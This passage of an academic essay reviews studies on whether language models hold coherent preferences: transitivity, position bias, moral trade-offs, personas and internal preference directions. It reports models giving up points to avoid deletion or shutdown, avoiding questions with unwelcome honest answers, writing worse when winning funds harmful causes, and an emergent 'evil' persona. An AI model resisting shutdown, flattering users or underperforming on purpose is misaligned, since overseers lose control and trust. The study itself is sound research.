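Wang and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as capability rose, even when models had to do the task they chose. They gave each of 20 models 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and had it choose one from each pair. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But the position of the questions affects this result, because Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair and didn't average over both orders. A model that always chose the first question would therefore produce as many cycles as coin tosses do. Under Mazeika and colleagues' method, the same model would count as indifferent throughout.

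When Wang and colleagues left out the six models most affected by position, the correlation was still −0.60, but the correlation between the models' ranks weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which could be chance with so few models. When they made a similar exclusion for choices between work tasks from various occupations, there was little sign of a trend (−0.25). Wang and colleagues regard the results for all the models as more representative, since choosing by position is incoherent too. Including all the models is reasonable if we want to know how consistently a model chooses, but we still wouldn't know whether the model has a ranking that position obscures.

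In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim about larger models more directly. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. The ladder for a new medicine might run from one that slightly eases symptoms to one that cures the disease. They compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model chooses the medicine over a holiday, it should also choose a better medicine over the same holiday.

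For each ladder and each of the 30 outcomes, they checked whether the model chose the higher rungs at least as often as the lower ones. The share of ladders that passed ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across models and averaged 59.5%. It didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on.

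These failures are not necessarily cycles in the models' preferences. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose between two rungs of one ladder, they took the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The models therefore resemble the graduate who preferred the better-paid teaching job to the ordinary one but could rank neither against nursing. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models usually chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1. But they ran the models at temperature 0, which makes even a narrow preference look decisive.

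A model can also pass without responding to the rungs. If it chooses the holiday every time, its seven win rates are all 0, so they never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58.0% of cases. GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had the lowest score, yet its choices showed such a trend in 87.4% of cases. The score therefore measures a mixture of coherence and decisiveness, and a low-scoring model's choices may still depend on how good an outcome is.

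### Trade-offs between moral violations

Wasson and colleagues tested whether models rank seven moral values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. The values are physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers took short descriptions of violations from an existing collection that people had rated for wrongness. In one, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel. In another, a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

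The researchers arranged the violations in six blocks, from most to least severe. Each block had seven violations, one of each principle, which made 21 pairs. For each pair, a model had to say which violation was morally worse, once in each order. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets across the five models. The researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the first token. They queried the models between January and April 2026 with reasoning turned off, and newer models have come out since.

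They tested each set for three things, similar to those in the earlier study of people's moral choices: a single ordering (weak stochastic transitivity), a decisive ordering that the model follows with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair, and a mixture of orderings, meaning some combination of the 5,040 possible orderings that reproduces the probabilities. The table also shows how many of the 420 groups of three violations formed a cycle for each model.

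| Model | Single ordering (of 12) | Decisive ordering (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Cycles (of 420) | Blocks with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 | 4 of 30 |

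A single ordering fitted 60% of the sets, far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices among seven options are transitive. This result conflicts less with Mazeika and colleagues' than it seems to, because the 39 cycles make up only 1.9% of all the sets of three, and GPT-5.2's rate was 0.5%. Even a low rate of cycles can rule out an ordering in many sets, because a full set of seven violations contains 35 sets of three and one cycle is enough. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contained exactly one cycle.

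The order of presentation is a more serious problem. Reversing it changed the model's ranking or the cycles in its choices in 26 of the 30 blocks. In one order, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven violations in its block. In the other, the squirrel came sixth, and the worst was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman. In 18 of the block's 21 pairs, Grok favoured the same label, "1" or "2", in both orders, even though the violations had changed places.

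Grok's two rankings were both transitive and count among the 36 successes. If the questions always put the same violation of a pair first, a model that chose only by position could produce a perfect ordering, like the animal that always went left while the experimenter put the larger portion there. A transitive ranking is better evidence if the model gives the same ranking when the order within each pair is reversed. Only two of the 30 blocks, both from GPT-5.2, met this condition. Two others, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, also gave the same result both times, but it was a cycle.

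These two cycles involved the same three violations: someone interrupting a mayor's speech, someone telling a woman she looks like her bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. They are the study's best candidates for real cyclical preferences, although a cycle counts here even if the model favours each option over the next by only 51% to 49%.

The poor fit of mixtures has a more technical explanation. Errors can make even an agent with a single ordering break the triangle condition, and at least three of the eight decisive sets failed the mixture test. If the probabilities are 0.99 for F over G, 0.99 for G over H and 0.95 for F over H, the first two minus the third equal 1.03, just above the limit of 1. In studies of people, such a small excess would usually be within a statistical test's allowance for chance. Wasson and colleagues made no such allowance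 because they knew the probabilities almost exactly. The mixture test was therefore stricter here, where only 13 of the 60 sets passed, than in the earlier study, where all 28 people did.

### How averages can hide cycles

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. For four of the five models, the averages fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Before averaging, most of these models' separate sets of probabilities had failed the mixture test, including all of Gemini's.

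Two opposite cycles show how this can happen:

| | F over G | G over H | H over F | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Cycle |
| Second set | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Opposite cycle |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Exact indifference |

The average satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, although the model was far from indifferent in either set. If the cycles differ slightly in strength, the average can give a strict ranking. For example, if the second set were 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which is still a cycle, the averages would be 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45, so F would rank above G, G above H, and F above H.

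If separate sets of choices all pass the mixture test, their average also passes, because a mixture of mixtures is also a mixture. But averaging can create or remove a single ordering. Llama 4's averages contained 11 cycles, more than twice as many as any of its separate sets.

Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking illusory, which seems too strong. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 transitive rankings, so the averages reflect a real tendency. People had also rated the violations of physical care as worse than those of loyalty in every block, so the models may have been responding to severity. The appendix also lists GPT-5.2's average ranking as its ranking for the fourth block, in both orders, which contradicts Wasson and colleagues' statement that the average rankings match none of the separate ones.

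They also averaged over the six blocks and the two orders together, but these should be kept separate. A model may reasonably rank the principles differently in each block, because the blocks contain different violations. Averaging over the two orders, which contain the same violations, can reveal a ranking that position obscures, as Mazeika and colleagues intended. Averaging over the orders alone would show how much of the apparent agreement comes from combining different blocks.

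### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reach a more favourable conclusion about mixtures. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people a runaway car might hit, the populations of cities, and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. They repeated every comparison in four wordings and with the items in both orders.

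The answers violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than would be expected from a single ranking with independent random errors that were equally likely for every pair, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. The models could still have a single ranking, because people and frogs also violate the strong condition when some pairs are harder to compare than others.

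Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with random errors and some choices made as if by coin toss. They hid the results for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted as well as or better than a single ordering, especially for the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

An effective number measures how many orderings a model uses. It is 2 for two equally common orderings and about 1.4 if the model uses one of the two 90% of the time. For the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.6 for a large sample of people. Several orderings can reflect confusion about facts rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one, probably because it was confused about Denver's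 population.

This is consistent with the poor fit of mixtures in Wasson and colleagues' study. Chawla and colleagues' model is itself a random utility model, so any probabilities it reproduced exactly would pass the mixture test. But they show only that several orderings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues show that no mixture reproduces most of their sets exactly.

Some of the orderings in Chawla and colleagues' mixture might also reflect how they asked the questions. They controlled for wording and position when they tested transitivity, but fitted the mixture to answers from all the wordings and both orders of the options together. And because each comparison was a separate question, the data can't show whether a model ever keeps one ordering for several choices in a row. Birnbaum's method of looking at combinations of choices could help, but only if researchers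 put several pairs in one conversation.

### Models that reason first

Reasoning before answering seems to help some models choose more consistently. Ajayi and colleagues ran their ladder test on six models with reasoning turned on and off, and the table shows how often each model's choices passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
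| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

All the large gains are within one model family, and GLM-4.5 got worse. The gains may also partly reflect more decisive answers, since reliable upward trends became less common in all three GPT-5.4 models.

Wang and colleagues found that models that reason are less biased by position. Given two equally attractive questions, a reasoning model with the average bias would choose the one in the favoured position 63% of the time, compared with 79% for a model that doesn't reason. For work tasks the figures are 64% and 92%. They compared different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee a single ordering. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, yet its choices in the moral dilemmas required almost five orderings.

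The most capable models in these studies, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all now have successors. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive. Researchers could test this by sampling answers instead of reading the first token. If they sampled 20 answers for each of the 126 pairs in each order, they would need 5,040 answers from each model, compared with about 420,000 in Ajayi and colleagues' study. They would then have to allow for chance, as researchers do with people, and this would also make the comparison with the 28 people fairer.

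## Whether a language model's ordering is a preference

Even if a model's choices form an ordering that stays the same when the options swap places, an observer needs further reason to say that the model prefers anything. A pair of scales also orders objects by weight, and the order stays the same when the objects swap pans. The observer could look at how the model arrives at its choices, or at whether the ranking also affects what it does in other situations.

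### Fixed weights and no memory

Piper applies the conditions for minimal psychological consistency only to human choosers. A language model may not meet condition (b), which requires a chooser to remember how the present options relate to the earlier ones. If researchers ask a model about F and G in one conversation and about G and H in another, the model has no record of its first answer when it gives the second. In this respect it is like Rex, who forgot his earlier choices and ended up with a cycle.

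Unlike Rex, the model may still take F over H. Its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, are the same in every conversation, so whatever made it favour F the first time will do so again. Piper seems to rule this out in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, where even being disposed to do x rather than y or z requires an agent to remember how x relates to the other two, at least from just before something triggers the disposition until she acts on it. But a model choosing between F and G needs no information about H, and it can choose just as consistently if H has never come up.

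This counts against (b) as a condition for choosing consistently, as did the imaginary chooser whose liking for each candy bar never changed. It doesn't follow that the model has what Piper calls a genuine preference. The model never compares F, G and H together in one conversation, and the researcher combines its answers into a ranking. Fixed weights act like the unchanging rule that *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* requires, but so does the mechanism of a pair of scales. If (b) is a condition for intentionally ranking three things, a model that answers one question per conversation doesn't meet it.

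Within a single conversation, a model can draw on earlier questions and answers because they remain in the text it processes. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that the model also carries forward internal information about that text. In one experiment the paper describes, Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line, and it guided the line towards that word.

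Models also seem to use their earlier choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) recommends a fresh conversation for each question, because a model that can see its earlier answers often adjusts later ones to fit. Piper's account predicts that anyone who remembers their earlier choices will do the same. This is a good reason for researchers to ask questions separately, but it means that the usual experiments study models when they can't see their earlier answers, which is when they are least like Winifred.

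### Whose preference it would be

The canteen customer is one person, so an observer knows whose choices she is recording. With a language model, there are several candidates for the agent making the choices.

| Candidate | What it is | Effect of an instruction to play a role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | The weights and design that all its conversations share | Brings out one of many rankings that the weights can produce |
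| A virtual instance | The model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware | Sets the instance's ranking, or changes it midway |
| A persona | A stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant | Puts a different chooser in charge |

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the first candidate, partly because the same weights behave so differently from one conversation to another. He favours the "thread", a conversation that can continue even if the company switches it to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, because a new model inherits only the transcript and might finish the rhyme above with "habit". Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of the computation are too weakly connected for anything to last through a conversation, and calls the apparent speaker a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that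 the model carries internal information forward.

Most experiments on transitivity are poor evidence about the preferences of a virtual instance, because each conversation contains only one choice. The male fruit flies described earlier also chose once each, and their ordering belonged to the group. Because instances share the same weights, we could credit each one with all the choices it would have made, but then they would have identical preferences and it would hardly matter which one we meant.

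Suppose a user now tells the model to play an evil character, and it starts to choose harmful tasks over harmless ones. If the preferences belong to the weights, they are like Cleopatra's: the weights consistently favour certain tasks under certain instructions, but favour no task independently of the instructions. If the preferences belong to the instance, it has changed its mind, and a user who keeps changing the instructions can make it like Clyde. Piper's complaint about Amos would also apply, since the instance changes its basic values so easily. If the preferences belong to the persona, the assistant hasn't changed its mind, because a different character is now choosing.

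The last answer makes each chooser more consistent, but we could abuse it just as we could abuse splitting options. If we attributed every reversal to a new persona, no persona could ever have a cycle. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this by counting only characters with a stable profile that we can recognise again. One of their examples comes from a model that researchers trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and said it would invite Hitler to dinner. This evil character appears without anyone asking for it, and researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that produce it. There would be no such evidence for a character that lasted for only one awkward answer.

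### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most studies ask models about outcomes that will never happen. Wang and colleagues wanted choices with consequences, so they made 20 models from ten providers begin the task they had chosen. They ran three experiments:

- Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
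- Models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers produced by letting models write whatever they liked and then working out what question would elicit such a text.
- Models chose between tasks from nine sectors of the economy and started work. The researchers cut them off after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this would happen.

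When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This gap was larger in more capable models. Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest. All 20 tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgements. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Converted into probabilities, the scores mean that a typical model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time, and an obscene question about 6% of the time. In the third experiment, professional and scientific work ranked high, and real estate and retail ranked low. Models agreed more about questions (a median rank correlation of 0.79) than about occupations (0.5 to 0.6).

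Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences. Models tend to avoid tedious work, though developers want them to do it because customers will pay for it. Saving effort doesn't explain this either, since models are more willing to take on creative work of the same length. Developers train models hard on coding and on helping people, yet the models would rather write reflective answers to abstract questions than troubleshoot a computer. Models also avoid real estate, though no one seems to have had any reason to teach them to.

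This shows that developers probably didn't intend the preferences, but training could still explain them. Models first learn from human writing, in which people complain about tedious work and avoid giving unwelcome news. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before the later training, so they couldn't test where the preferences came from. They suspect that training on human approval produced the aversion to unwelcome truths. The result for leisure questions may also partly reflect how the questions were written, because an AI system wrote them while people wrote the others, and the models also preferred well-written questions.

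Still, the experiments are better evidence of preferences than answers to hypothetical questions about kayaks, because the ranking determines what the model does next. But they don't show that a model would work to get a task it likes, as the mink worked to reach their pool.

Developers run similar tests. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include choices between tasks but cover only five features: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The reports also cover only Anthropic's models, so they can't show which preferences models from different companies share.

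### Trading points against deletion

If a model really disprefers something, it should give up more to avoid a severe version than a mild one. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. They told the model to maximise its points, but also that picking 3 would bring something bad, with a severity from 0 to 10. The threats were shutdown, deletion, human oversight, restricted capabilities and less computing power. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers asked each of eight models 50 times at every level of severity.

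That makes 48 combinations of a model and a consequence. In 23 of them, choices changed with the severity by more than chance would explain. Mikaelson and colleagues count only five as coherent, because they also require a large change that is either smooth or a single switch. They classify 22 as unstable. Some examples show what the labels cover:

| Model and threat | When it stops picking 3 | Label |
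| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1, deletion | As soon as severity is above 0 | Single switch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, deletion | At severity 5 | Single switch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, restricted capabilities | Gradually, passing one half near 5 | Gradual |
| GPT-4o, deletion | Passes one half near 4 | Unstable |
| GPT-4o, shutdown | Seldom picks 3 even at 0 | Unstable |
| Claude Opus 4.1, shutdown | Its choices never change | Minimal change |

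The "unstable" label is too broad. A model counts as gradual or as a single switch only if its share of 3s never rises as the threat gets worse. If a model's true chance of picking 3 fell evenly from 95% at severity 0 to 5% at severity 10, its measured share would still rise somewhere by chance more often than not, because there are only 50 answers at each level. The model would then count as unstable. This may have happened with GPT-4o's choices about deletion. On the fitted curve, its chance of picking 3 falls from about 98% at severity 0 to less than 1% at severity 10, which is a clear response to the threat.

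GPT-4o's choices about shutdown are stronger evidence against a preference. At severity 0 there is no threat, so it should pick 3, but the fitted curve gives it only about a 10% chance of doing so. It seems to react to the mention of shutdown more than to the prospect of it. Claude Opus 4.1 gives up points to avoid the slightest threat of deletion but none to avoid the most severe shutdown. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that Claude models respond to a few specific threats and don't weigh trade-offs in general.

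A model that always picks 3 may be following its instructions, which set points as the goal. It may also treat deletion as unlikely because the game is only text in a prompt. So the 26 combinations with no trade-off are weak evidence that models have no preferences about these things. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid deletion only so that they can score in later rounds, by telling them that this was the final round. The changes in behaviour didn't fit that explanation.

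The result for free time also contrasts with Wang and colleagues' experiment. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no amount of promised free time changed its choices in the game. But a model never receives the free time that a prompt promises, whereas a model that chooses a leisure question does get to answer it.

### Stated principles and choices in context

Language models' choices often differ from the principles they state, as people's do. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 questions about general principles, then wrote scenarios in which each principle would apply. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what a self-driving car should do if it will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. They measured the gap between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it chooses in line with it. A model that endorses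 a principle nine times in ten and follows it five times in ten has a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Not all of these gaps are inconsistencies. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The model then plays Peter, who must choose between a richer woman and a more attractive one. Because the first question is about people in general, someone could consistently answer yes and still choose the richer woman. Wang and colleagues add that the scenarios are hypothetical, so the choices in them are stated preferences too.

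Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference that it lacks. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models could also answer "equal" or "it depends" about the values, they did so in at least 48% of comparisons. Leaving out these answers raised the correlation between one Llama model's two rankings from about 0.2 to 0.7, so this model's firm opinions about values help predict its choices. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Like the graduate with two job offers, these models may rank some pairs but not others.

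Mahajan and colleagues also reminded each model of its own ranking before giving it the dilemmas. The reminder seldom brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices fit their rankings less well. Savage revised his preferences when someone pointed out a cycle in them, and a chooser that treated the ranking as its own should similarly have found the reminder useful. But the dilemmas were more complicated than Savage's gambles, and a person's list of values might not settle them either.

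### Whether models work for what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder. They first had seven models choose between outcomes of the same type, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. A single ranking predicted 94% of the choices that weren't used to build it. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models judged the entries without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

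| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so this isn't because they were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent ranking of outcomes isn't evidence that those outcomes motivate it.

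This is the best evidence against treating such rankings as preferences in the ordinary sense, but many of the comparisons were between two good outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and still do equally good work for both. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so outcomes can affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, which suggests that this effect depends more on training than on a model's own ranking.

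In a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. Results from games are similarly mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what models do in the final round of several games with predictions based on their answers to direct questions. There are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves.

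### Evidence from inside models

A mentalist would want to know whether anything inside a model represents one task as better than another and so leads the model to choose it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports the most direct search for such a representation. The researchers had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. They then looked for a direction in each model's internal activity such that tasks with higher utilities lie further along it. On new tasks, positions along this direction correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

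Such a direction might represent only what a task is about. For example, if a model likes mathematics, a detector for mathematics will predict its choices. To test this, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the character the model played. Under the default assistant, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones, and under an evil character the order reversed. A separate program that encodes only the content of the text didn't show this reversal. Telling the model "you adore cheese" also raised the scores of tasks about cheese.

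Adding the direction to Gemma's internal activity on the words describing one task, and subtracting it on the words describing the other, moved Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same intervention worked on six other characters, and it could make a character choose a task that went against the character's instructions, so the direction doesn't just represent obedience to the role.

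That is strong evidence by the standards of this debate, at least for Gemma. The intervention didn't work on Qwen. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it is probably broader than liking for tasks and may represent something more like approval.

Finding a cause inside the model isn't enough to show that its ordering is a preference. Models have strong habits of word order, such as writing "men and women" rather than the reverse. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strength of these habits can also be read from a model's internal activity, and that changing the activity changes the word order. These results don't show that the model wants men to come first. The task experiments go further by showing that the scores change when the current character evaluates the same task differently.

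### Interpretation or imitation

Interpretivists welcome the internal evidence but don't require it. Like Dennett, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman judge attributions of beliefs and desires by how well they predict behavior, and they apply this test to language models. Beckmann and Butlin add that the attributed beliefs and desires should be coherent and fairly simple. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this kind of test to an AI agent that plans a Valentine's Day party. The agent's actions make sense if we suppose that it wants the party to happen and believes that guests need invitations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use a more demanding test that considers both a model's dispositions to act and its internal representations.

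The opposing view is that a model trained to predict human writing will reproduce people's rankings without sharing them. For example, in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the prompt gave them a reason to indulge, such as buying a special treat. People do this because they enjoy treats, but a model never gets to eat or use what it chooses.

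Both views predict that models will choose transitively and that role-play will change what they choose, so neither finding helps to decide between them. They disagree about whether a ranking inferred from one kind of choice should predict a model's other behaviour. It should if the interpretivist is right to attribute a preference. If a model is only imitating, its behaviour should follow what it has learned about how people or AI assistants act in each situation, whether or not that makes it consistent across situations. The findings on donation advice and refusals favour the interpretivist, and those on effort and games favour imitation.

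If a model is imitating people, telling it what people prefer should also change its choices. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) sets up a test of this with two invented currencies of equal value. In one condition, the models are told that people tend to favour one of the currencies. In a control condition, they are told only that people prefer 28 units of one to 26 of the other, which doesn't suggest that people favour either currency. If a model's choices depend only on the amount of money, neither statement should change them.

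Wang and colleagues' results would be evidence against imitation if they showed that models have preferences people lack. But the researchers didn't give the same choices to people, who also tend to dislike tedious work and awkward truths. The leisure questions are more likely to reveal such a preference, since few people left to themselves would write an essay on stillness. Even so, a model that chooses to write one might be imitating the thoughtful machines of fiction.

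Saying that a model is "only imitating" also makes sense only if there is something to contrast the imitation with. An actor who plays Romeo doesn't want to die. We know this because he has preferences of his own, which explain why he took the part and what he would do if the theatre caught fire. If a model were like the actor, we might find a ranking that stays the same whichever character it plays. Researchers who studied Gemma looked for such a ranking and found no clear sign of one. They may have missed it, but for now the characters are better candidates for having preferences than anything that might be playing them.

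The case for calling a language model's ordering a preference is strongest for the helpful assistant's ranking of tasks. That ranking governs what the assistant goes on to do, models from different companies share much of it, and in one model researchers have found and changed an internal state that drives such choices. The case is much weaker for rankings of outcomes in the world, such as whose lives are saved. Models rank these outcomes very consistently when asked, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that they do better work to bring about the outcomes they rank higher.
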